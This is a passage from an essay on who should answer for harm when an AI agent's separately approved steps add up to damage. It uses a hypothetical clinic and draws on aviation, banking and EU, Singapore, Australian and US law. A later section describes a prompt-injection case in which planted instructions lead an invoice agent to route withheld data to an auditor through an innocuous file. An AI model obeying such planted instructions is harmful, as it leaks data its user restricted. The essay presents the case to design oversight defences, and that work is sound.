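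What Boeing's senior leaders knew is still in dispute. Subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian are suing Boeing, alleging that it overstated the aircraft's safety. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that they want a former executive to testify about what top leaders heard while Boeing was developing the plane.

### Whether the reforms made anyone answerable

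Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. A company that knowingly withholds this information faces civil penalties. The act also protects the right of authorized representatives at Boeing and other companies to speak directly to FAA staff. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates related safety findings.

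These provisions address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but mainly by giving the regulator better information. The act also required the FAA to work with other countries on revising the rules for modified aircraft, so that regulators would evaluate changes in the context of the whole aircraft, as JATR had recommended. This would give somebody the task of assessing the changes' combined effect, but would not by itself specify who is responsible for it.

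A 2024 FAA rule comes closer. It requires major aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, an organized process for finding and controlling risks, as airlines already did. Each company must identify an "accountable executive" who controls the necessary money and staff and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. Investigators of a future crash would know whom to question first. But the executive answers for the safety of the company's operations in general, and the rule does not require a separate person to be responsible for the combined effect of changes to one aircraft. Teal had a role much closer to that, and he approved the redesign without knowing how many sensors it used.

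## Choosing who will own the outcome before the plan runs

Boeing had managers for every part of the 737 MAX, but none of them effectively checked what the changes to MCAS did in combination. Thompson would give that kind of task to his overseers, so it is clear in advance whom to blame if nobody does it. He calls this prospective design responsibility.

Thompson assigns responsibility in advance because looking back for whoever designed a bad process runs into the problem of many hands again. Many people have usually shaped the process over many years, and some of them have left. The people who noticed its defects may not have been the ones with the power to fix them. He thinks an organization needs new offices dedicated to oversight, rather than an extra line in existing job descriptions, though he admits that this involves even more people.

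A clinic can make ownership of the outcome a separate duty, write it down, and assign it to someone before the agent sends its first request, even though it would hardly create a new office for a two-week plan to save storage.

### Independence and knowledge

Thompson wants overseers to be independent and to know a lot about what they oversee. An overseer who is free from pressure and knows the organization well cannot use the two general excuses for individuals, compulsion and ignorance. Choosing an owner who meets both requirements therefore removes in advance the excuses that made the clinic's managers so hard to blame.

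Overseers need to know about patterns that have not caused trouble yet, but they also need to be independent of the people they watch. These requirements conflict because overseers learn about such patterns mostly from experience inside the organization and from friends, so the more they know, the more they may depend on the people they are supposed to watch.

Thompson's example is the agency that regulated offshore drilling before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Its job was both to promote drilling and to make it safe, and some of its top officials received perks from the industry. The government later split the agency into three to separate the conflicting tasks. But the people who understood drilling well enough to regulate it still came from the same backgrounds as the people they regulated, and tended to see things as the industry did.

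Thompson suggests adding a second body with a different outlook, such as a council of local citizens, at the same level as the experts. Putting one overseer above another raises the question of who oversees the higher one, and there is no obvious place to stop. If a higher body is necessary, he would give it a different job from the body below. He approves of a proposal for a board that would have stopped banks from shopping around for generous ratings by choosing which agency rated each new asset-based bond. The board would not have checked the ratings itself. The US Senate adopted the proposal, but Congress left it out of the final law.

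An AI agent can ease the conflict, because an outsider can read a record of the agent's changes without befriending anyone. But people often voice their doubts only to colleagues, as some of Boeing's engineers did, and the record won't contain those doubts.

### The last approver

The simplest choice is whoever gives the final approval. Organizations don't need to appoint anyone new, and the final approver is the last person who can reject the plan.

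In the clinic case, this would be the fifth manager. When she approved, she didn't know that the clinic could already no longer restore its records. Nobody could have told her in advance that she would be the owner, because the agent chose the order of the requests. If one person approves every step, that person is also likely to be least attentive at the last approval, since refusals in Anthropic's test became rarer as the session went on.

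Making her the owner would put her in the position that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes, where a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure although she had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she would absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging. The operators made mistakes, but so did the managers and the people who designed the control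 room.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had established the cause before the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents, when the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

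Approval prompts can easily produce them. Elish discusses Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automated lane change by pressing the turn signal. That kind of approval takes almost no thought but leaves clear evidence that a human agreed. At the clinic, an investigator would find the fifth manager's click long before working out who had left the three-safeguard rule out of the agent's instructions.

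Any outcome owner could become a crumple zone, not only the last approver. Thompson holds that responsibility has to match accountability, so the person who must answer for an outcome should be someone who contributes to it. An organization should therefore ask an owner to answer only for what she can see and stop, get her agreement before the plan starts, and involve her throughout. An owner who first hears of a plan when it is going wrong is in a similar position to the pilots of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly an aircraft they were used to monitoring. They misunderstood the situation, and the aircraft crashed within about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people aboard.

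An inquiry should not stop at the owner, even a well-equipped one. Elish notes that people usually use "human error" to mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

The last approver is a good owner when they can see the whole result and nothing irreversible has happened yet. An editor who approves an agent's finished newsletter before it goes out can reasonably answer for it.

### The person who set the goal

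Whoever set the goal or approved the original plan is involved from the start, knows what the plan is for, and can change it. At the clinic, the decision to cut storage costs also passed the but-for test, which none of the five later approvals did.

This person usually wants the plan to succeed, however, which makes them poorly suited to decide when to stop it. Thompson writes that credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to some of the riskiest mortgage securities before the 2007 financial crisis. Rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. An operations manager who has promised to halve the storage bill is under similar pressure, on a smaller scale. She may also know little about how the plan will be carried out, since the agent decides much of that after she has approved it.

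These objections matter less if the person who set the goal would also bear the loss. Someone who asks an agent to tidy her own photographs should own the result. The same goes for a manager whose plan affects only her own team and is easy to reverse. When the savings go to one department and the risks to patients, someone other than the person who set the goal should own the outcome, or at least be able to stop the plan.

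### Someone from outside the plan

An independent overseer has no savings target to meet. She can also look after several plans and notice when two of them rely on the same safeguard. She is most useful when the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who had no say.

But she may not understand what she is looking at. Adding overseers may not help. Several agencies were partly responsible for overseeing the drilling in the Gulf, but Thompson points out that none had overall authority. If the clinic asked its auditor, insurer and privacy officer to monitor the agent, each might assume that another was counting the safeguards.

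A senior executive has the authority to stop work in several departments at once, which an overseer may lack. She is often the only possible owner of a plan that crosses departments whose managers cannot overrule one another. But she is likely to be far from the details, and if she owns fifty plans, she will probably sign whatever she is given. Thompson also warns of the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" after a disaster, suffers few consequences, and thereby cuts short the search for anyone else who was responsible.

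An executive needs authority as well as a senior title to own an outcome. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States created a National Intelligence Director to take personal responsibility for coordinating the intelligence agencies. According to Thompson, the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. An organization that cannot give an executive real control over a plan should not name her as its owner.

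For most plans, the executive's better role is to choose the owner and support her when she says no.

### The organization or another AI agent

The deploying organization should take responsibility for every plan its agents carry out. It remains when employees leave, it can pay compensation, and it may have legal duties of its own. Its staff may also collectively know everything needed to prevent the harm, as the clinic's staff did.

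Thompson objects to holding *only* the organization responsible, because its members are then all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Individuals also suffer the consequences of a fine and have to carry out any reforms, so someone still has to decide who should do what. If only the clinic as a whole owns the outcome, none of the five managers knows whether counting the safeguards is her job.

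A second AI agent could easily read every request, compare each with the rule, and keep count at any hour. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, which is a good reason to have software check for known dangers in any plan with more changes than a person can follow.

But watching an outcome is different from answering for it. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because nonhuman entities cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. An agent has no salary or license to lose. It could give the patients an accurate account of the five removals, but someone would still have to decide what the clinic owed them. Making one agent the team's safety lead may improve the team's behavior, but a human should still own the outcome.

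### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain's financial regulators have about ten years' experience of naming owners in advance. The government's cash outlay on bank rescues after the financial crisis peaked at £133 billion, yet regulators seldom took action against the people who had run the banks. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), blamed an "accountability firewall". Senior bankers claimed they hadn't known about the failings, or that a committee had made the decision. Regulators already had to approve people for important jobs, but the approval carried no meaningful responsibilities.

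The Commission proposed that banks assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that once regulators had successfully taken action against a bank, the relevant manager would have to show that she had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

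The regime that began in 2016 kept the named managers but not the reversed burden of proof. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and a separate map shows how the managers' responsibilities fit together. Regulators assess whether she is fit for the job before she takes it. Under the duty of responsibility, they can punish her if the firm breaks a rule in her area, but they must show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

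This is a sensible standard for an outcome owner too. She has to explain a bad outcome whatever she did, but she is to blame only if she did too little to prevent it. The regime gives managers few new powers, and works mainly by assigning duties to people whose jobs already give them authority.

When an owner is unexpectedly away, the "12-week rule" lets a firm fill the role with someone the regulators have not approved. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) relaxed the rule, so firms now have 12 weeks to apply for approval rather than 12 weeks to obtain it. Several firms asked for about twice as long, but the authority refused because gaps in accountability could make firms less safe. It also applied the senior managers' conduct rules to these stand-ins. One respondent thought it unreasonable to hold them to the same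 standard as permanent managers. The authority replied that it already considers how long someone has been in the job when deciding whether they took reasonable steps.

Evidence that the regime works is weaker than evidence that firms take it seriously. The Prudential Regulation Authority says the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer, but the authority helps run it. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 responses to a consultation, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations. Most respondents wanted to cut paperwork without reducing accountability. They complained about updating statements of responsibilities for minor changes such as temporary delegation, though some thought the legal requirements kept responsibilities from becoming diluted. Several firms reported that the prospect of individual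 accountability put off candidates from abroad, especially Americans. This suggests the duty worries people, but it isn't evidence that the duty makes them more careful.

The government's response doesn't say how many managers regulators have punished or compare failures before and after 2016. It sets out plans to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the law and let regulators set their own, as part of an effort to halve the regime's administrative burden.

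Halving the paperwork may be right for a bank, where a manager often keeps the same responsibilities for years. The Prudential Regulation Authority now lets firms submit updated statements within a six-month window. An AI agent could complete a dozen plans in that time, so each plan needs its own short statement that names an owner who is available while the agent works.

### Duty holders in UK military aviation

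Military aviation is a closer parallel, because its named owners answer for the combined condition of an aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the loss.

The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show that it was safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *The Nimrod Review*) and found that it missed the key dangers, even with an independent adviser involved.

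Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. He explained in a 2013 speech, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that many of them aimed to clarify who was responsible for what. The government accepted 80, including what his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, called an entirely new duty holder structure.

The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* describes how the armed forces name duty holders, who are responsible for risks to life, at three levels: the head of the service, the command that operates the aircraft, and the unit that flies it. Each duty holder passes on authority in a formal letter, and Haddon-Cave insisted that whoever grants authority must remain responsible. He also had the letters renamed from "letters of delegation", which may have sounded too much like handing a problem to someone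 else.

A chief engineer and a senior operator support each duty holder at the command and unit levels. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can go directly to a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, without asking their superiors. Such direct access would have been useful at Boeing, where representatives had to try to settle their concerns inside the company first.

Duty holders also have to keep looking at the whole aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Military Airworthiness Review and Certification* requires a review at least once a year to confirm each aircraft's configuration and airworthiness, after which a reviewer can issue a certificate on the unit-level duty holder's behalf. The command-level duty holder must assure the safety case every year (Military Aviation Authority, 2022). These yearly checks give someone a regular chance to notice that several changes,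 each acceptable on its own, have together made an aircraft unsafe. An agent can make all its changes in an afternoon, so its owner would need to repeat such a check after every change that matters rather than once a year.

The audit panel examined the system in 2012, two years after the regulator began work. It found the structure in place, and duty holders said they had received and understood their letters. It also found that the many new regulations had created what it called a "bow wave" of work for duty holders. The regulator still lacked some of its staff and had not fully used the information in its safety reporting system. Responsibilities between duty holders and the organizations that support them still needed clarifying, and the ideas had not fully reached the smaller units.

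These findings show that a large organization can appoint owners with real authority within a few years. The panel checked whether the ministry had carried out Haddon-Cave's recommendations, but it did not check whether there were fewer accidents, so the findings do not show that flying became safer.

Three levels of duty holder bring back some of the difficulty Thompson sees in stacking overseers. Some military flying has a single accountable manager instead. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Information and Procedures* (2022) contrasts the duty holder system with this arrangement, in which one person is legally accountable for risk to life and cannot transfer that accountability. Three levels make sense for an air force, because a squadron commander cannot buy new aircraft and the head of the service cannot inspect every engine, but a clinic is small enough for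 one owner.

### An owner for the clinic

The clinic should choose its head of patient records to own the outcome, if it has one and she is not one of the five approvers. She knows, or can quickly learn, that any three safeguards are enough. Her superiors judge her on whether doctors can access the records, so she has little to gain from the savings. The operations manager may understand the storage system better but wants the plan to succeed.

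The head of the clinic has the most authority, but she has many other duties and may not know the difference between a backup and a spare copy. She should appoint someone else in writing to own the outcome, and remain answerable for that choice. Software can keep the count. The clinic remains responsible for compensating the patients.

The letter of appointment can be short. It might say that while the plan is running, the head of patient records is responsible for the clinic's ability to restore its records, that the agent may not remove a safeguard without her consent, and that she can pause the plan at any time. It should also name a deputy, and if neither is available, the agent waits.

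If the agent removes a safeguard without telling her, she still owes the patients an explanation, but the blame may belong to whoever set up the agent. If it asks her and she approves a third removal without checking how many safeguards are already gone, she is responsible for failing to check.

The owner might be too cautious, because she would suffer from a loss of records and gain nothing from lower costs. If she refused everything, the plan would be pointless. The letter should therefore also say that the clinic accepts the removal of two safeguards, and let the operations manager appeal to the head of the clinic if the owner refuses either one. It should also say that nobody in the clinic can approve a third removal over her objection until the clinic has added another safeguard.

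## What law and official guidance say about who answers for AI agents

The clinic would be appointing an outcome owner by choice, because neither the EU's AI Act nor the official guidance from Singapore and Australia requires an organization to name one person who answers for the combined effect of its agent's permitted steps. The Act requires human oversight of some systems, the guidance recommends dividing responsibilities clearly, and liability law determines who pays if harm still occurs.

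### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider puts the system on the market, and the deployer, here the clinic, uses it.

*Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" (humans, as opposed to companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

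According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must "assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority". They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

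An overseer with the authority to stop the agent could have saved the clinic's records. But the clinic could also comply by assigning each of the five managers to oversee the requests that reached her, if each had the right training and support. The wording does not require any of them to watch the total across all five. The duty belongs to the clinic, so the overseers do not answer personally to a regulator, whereas bankers do under Britain's Senior Managers Regime.

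Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. Providers must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for deployers to adopt, but the researchers think the Act does not oblige deployers to adopt them. This reading is open to doubt because deployers must follow the instructions for use. They may also organize their resources freely "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which presupposes that they will implement them. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, which may settle the question. Even if deployers must adopt the measures, the clinic would only have to carry out those its provider had thought of.

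None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The clinic's agent may not be high-risk anyway. Managing storage is not one of the eight areas, so the agent would probably have to qualify as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The July amendment excludes systems that serve only purposes like efficiency or automation and have nothing to do with safety, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health. Losing patient records could endanger health, so a regulator could cite the inclusion while the clinic cites the exclusion.

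The clinic's duties could also depend on documents that the provider wrote before the clinic bought the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the agent is not high-risk, about the only relevant duty the clinic has is to support its staff's AI literacy, and it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

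### The Act's own problem of many hands

Usually one company trains the model underlying an agent, another builds the agent, and a third deploys it. The Act gives each of them duties and expects the later ones to rely on information from the earlier ones. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this reliance fails for agents. A model developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once an agent has particular tools and permissions. The deployer knows the setting but may know too little about the model to judge the risk. All three companies could do what the Act requires without anyone having assessed the risks of the whole system.

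The makers of the tools that agents use are even harder to place under the Act, because they are neither model providers nor system providers. Suppose the clinic's agent removes safeguards by sending commands to an outside backup company. The company has an exact count of the remaining copies on its computers, so it is better placed than any manager to refuse the third removal, but the Act does not require it to check that count.

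The Act relies mainly on contracts to fill this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which narrows the gap somewhat. But the clinic is not a party to that agreement, and suppliers who release their tools to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt.

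Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. This could help regulators notice a fault common to many agents, but they would not learn from it that one clinic had only two safeguards left.

### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents, "emphasising that humans are ultimately accountable" (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026, from the digital ministry, MDDI). The current version of the guidance, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), developed by the government agency IMDA, states that the organizations that deploy agents "and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions".

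At the clinic, that covers the organization and all five managers without distinguishing between them. IMDA recognizes that accountability can become diffuse when many people are involved, and offers a sample division of work. Leaders set the goals and limits for agents, product teams build and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. Counting the remaining safeguards could fall under the leaders' limits or the product team's monitoring, so a clinic that copied the list would still have to decide who does it.

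One of IMDA's case studies describes a role closer to that of an outcome owner. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the application and for adequate human oversight. A clinic could easily borrow this role but would need to adapt it, because PwC's owner answers for an application in continuing use, while the clinic needs someone to answer for the cumulative changes to one plan.

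The advice on approvals mostly concerns single actions. IMDA recommends requiring human approval before irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data, and keeping approval requests short but clear about the risk. Another of its case studies, on the software company Dayos, shows how such advice can miss a cumulative harm. Dayos scored each type of IT request for how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Because the score is set for the type of request, if the clinic used the same method, removing a safeguard would get the same score whether five safeguards remained or three.

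IMDA addresses cumulative effects in its advice on managing changes, and warns that small modifications to a complex system can cascade. It recommends that organizations define in advance what will trigger a review, and that they conduct a full review for material changes. Most of its examples are changes to the agent or its circumstances, such as a new model or tool. In the clinic's case, the change was one the agent made to the storage, but the clinic could apply the same idea by making the second removal trigger a review of the whole plan.

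The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the Gradient Institute, a research organization, but did not commit itself to any action. The report sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organization may control them all, several organizations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. For each risk, the report identifies who is in a position to act.

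Reid and colleagues study failures that arise between AI agents, so a clinic with a single agent is outside their main subject. If the clinic had used five agents, one for each safeguard, it would have controlled them all and could have stopped any of them. If the backup company had run its own agent, the clinic would have needed the company's help to stop it. An outcome owner needs to know which agents she can stop without outside help. But being able to act is different from having a duty to act, and Reid and colleagues' report makes no policy recommendations about who should have that duty.

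### Paying when several parties contributed

Suppose a doctor at the clinic gives a patient an antibiotic she is allergic to, because the record of her allergy is gone. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it. The patient would have to rely on other laws.

The most obvious defendant for the patient to sue is the clinic. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, but this requires at least one negligent employee. If all five managers have good excuses, the patient would argue that the clinic itself was negligent, because it let an agent remove safeguards without arranging for anyone to keep count of the removals. A court could accept this without finding any manager at fault. Negligence law can avoid much of the problem of many hands because the court can compare what the clinic did with what a reasonable clinic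 would have arranged.

If the agent's developer is also at fault, many legal systems apply joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect the full amount from either party. Whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), salt water escaped from two companies' pipelines into a lake and killed the fish. The companies had acted independently, and the lake's owner could not prove how much of the damage each had done. The Texas Supreme Court held that he could recover the full damages from either company.

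This rule matters most when one defendant cannot pay. Say the patient's losses are $100,000, a court puts 70% of the fault on the clinic and 30% on the developer, and the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the clinic pays the full $100,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, the clinic pays $70,000 and the patient does not recover the other $30,000.

California mixes the two rules. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. If $60,000 of the patient's losses are economic, the clinic would pay all of that and 70% of the remaining $40,000, or $88,000 in total. Australian states generally divide liability for economic loss and property damage by fault, but exclude personal injury claims.

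The patient must still prove that each defendant contributed. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this may be nearly impossible when agents from several companies pass work to one another and nobody records the handoffs. She proposes mandatory logs at every handoff and clear rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume, unless someone shows otherwise, that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. Contribution is easier to prove in the clinic case because it involves one agent and five dated approvals.

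### Claims against the maker of the agent

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives the patient another basis for a claim against the developer. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective agent can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the agent was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume either one if the claimant has shown it is likely. EU countries must apply the directive to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026.

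Several companies can be jointly and severally liable under the directive, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that someone else's conduct contributed to the harm. The developer of the clinic's agent therefore could not use the five approvals to lower the patient's award, although it might try to recover part of the money from the clinic afterward.

The patient would first have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. That could be difficult, since the agent described every change accurately and waited for permission. Her best argument is that an agent that can delete backups should report how many are left.

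Even if she won, the directive would cover her injury but not the loss of the records. It excludes data used for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim. It also does not apply to the clinic or the managers, who only used the product.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, neither the clinic nor the developer could defend itself by arguing that the agent alone was to blame, or that the agent's autonomy left a responsibility gap.

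The statute does not create a new kind of liability. The patient still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and defendants can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to other people's fault. A manager can still argue that she had no way of knowing about the other removals, because that defense does not blame the AI's autonomy.

AB 316, as worded, denies the defense to every company that developed, modified or used the AI. This answers Srinivasan's objection that the statute does not specify which company loses the defense when several companies' systems interact. She is right, however, that it leaves open how those companies should share the cost.

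### Adding together what employees knew

Each manager knew about only one removal. The clinic may also be able to plead ignorance, unless the law counts its employees' combined knowledge as its own.

The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not file the reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies should not escape liability by dividing duties and knowledge among their staff.

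The checks resemble the clinic's requests, since each was under the limit and only the total was over it. If the same rule applied to the clinic, a court would add the managers' knowledge of the five removals to the operations manager's knowledge that three safeguards had to remain. The clinic would then have known that it could no longer restore its records, although no single employee knew this.

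The bank's crime also required willfulness. For that, the appeals court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, rather than simply adding up what its employees knew. Later courts have often drawn the same distinction between knowing facts and having a guilty state of mind. In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to combine several employees' careless handling of a shipment of carpets into willful misconduct by the airline.

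*Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010) concerned a nursing home resident who left the building in her wheelchair without her required alarm bracelet and died after falling down the front steps. Prosecutors wanted to charge the company with manslaughter by combining what different employees had known and done. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled that they could not, because the company could be guilty only if at least one employee had acted recklessly. The same year, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a federal appeals court ruled that employees' combined knowledge could not prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money.

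Other courts have been more receptive. In 2010, a gas pipeline owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. When the government prosecuted the company for violating pipeline safety rules, the trial court let prosecutors rely on the combined knowledge of the company's employees. The court reasoned that a company with a legal duty to prevent violations can willfully disregard that duty even if no single employee does.

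The doctrine is therefore most useful when a law gives an organization a specific duty and makes liability depend on whether it knew certain facts. It is much less reliable as proof of recklessness or dishonesty, and the US Supreme Court has not settled how far it goes. It also applies only to the organization, so a manager does not become liable because of what her colleagues knew.

A patient suing for negligence would hardly need the doctrine, because she only has to show what the clinic should have known. The agent's log would help her show this, since it listed all five removals in one place. It is harder to say whether such a log also counts as the clinic's actual knowledge, because the courts developed the doctrine for what employees know.

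### Who would pay and explain at the clinic

The clinic's most specific duties come from privacy and health-data laws that were not written for AI agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to take appropriate security measures, including ones that let them restore personal data after an incident. The clinic would normally have 72 hours to report the loss to the data protection authority, and would have to tell the patients if the loss put them at high risk. Patients can claim compensation if a breach of the regulation harms them.

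In the United States, the federal law HIPAA requires most clinics to keep retrievable copies of electronic health records and to name a security official responsible for their security policies. That official comes closest to being an outcome owner in any of these laws, but she could write an excellent backup policy without hearing that an agent was removing safeguards. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. The law requires clinics to notify patients of breaches involving improper access or disclosure, so patients might learn little about a deletion until a lawsuit forced the managers to testify.

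| | Who would pay an injured patient | Who would have to explain | What remains unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The clinic if it broke its duties, and the developer if the agent was defective | The clinic, to the data protection authority and usually to patients | Which overseer watches the total |
| California | The clinic and the developer, if each was at fault | The clinic and its staff, mainly through a lawsuit | Who checks each plan against the backup policy |
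| Singapore | The guidance does not decide this, so the courts would | The clinic and its human overseers, under voluntary guidance | Which team counts the safeguards |
| Australia | The report does not decide this, so the courts would | Whoever the clinic's own rules or a court requires | Whether those positioned to act must do so |

In all four places, the clinic is far more likely to pay than any of its managers. It has more money and probably insurance, and an employer usually pays for harm its staff carelessly cause at work. This is good for the patients, but it gives individual managers little financial reason to ask about the other safeguards.

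A letter appointing an outcome owner could also affect the lawsuit. If the owner did her job badly, the patient's lawyer would use the letter to show that the clinic had recognized the danger. If there was no letter, the lawyer would ask the head of the clinic whose job it had been to count the safeguards, and she would have to say that nobody had been given that job.

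## What the owner must be able to see and stop

Appointing an owner doesn't help if she sees only what the managers saw. Suppose the head of patient records receives a copy of each request, and each copy describes one removal. She might remember the first two when the third arrives, but if they came days apart among hundreds of others, or went to her deputy, she would know no more than the third manager did. She needs to see what the next step would do combined with the earlier ones, and have the power to stop it.

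### A forbidden result made of permitted steps

Hossain and colleagues illustrate cumulative authorization failures with an agent that handles invoices. A user asks it to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would give the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold.

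Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if a reviewer can spot it from the request alone, such as a transfer to a banned recipient. A reviewer can spot a cumulative violation only by connecting the request with earlier events. Highlighting the recipient's name would help with local violations but not with report.csv, because the recipient is fine and the problem is how the agent made the file.

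Ordinary permission checks miss outcomes that no single approval authorized. According to *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), permission checks, classifiers and policy engines all judge individual actions against a fixed set of rules. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a series of permitted actions can still break a rule about the state of the whole system. One such rule is that at least three safeguards must remain.

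### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and a monitor that supplies its facts. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It records each operation the agent carries out, with the exact files, recipients and settings involved and the effect that followed. It never relies on the agent's own account.
2. It tracks what each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it. This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything sensitive from a given source.
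3. Before an action with consequences, it projects the combined effect of that action and the earlier ones. Here, the effect is that a file descended from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor.
4. It compares this effect with the user's original restriction. The result is "unknown" if the records are incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

Keeping "unknown" separate prevents a gap in the records from passing as evidence of safety.

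The reviewer sees the user's restriction word for word, the exact transfer awaiting approval, and one sentence that connects the file's history to the transfer. She can open the events behind that sentence. The screen does not show the monitor's verdict, so she still has to decide whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

At the clinic, the useful part of the monitor would be its running record of which safeguards the agent had removed, since where files came from didn't matter there. But the monitor would probably have returned "allowed" for all five removals, because the clinic never told the agent that three safeguards had to remain. The monitor can only compare an effect with a written restriction, so an owner has to state the result she is protecting before any software can check it.

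### Whether people decide better with it

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged twelve requests, six of them forbidden:

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
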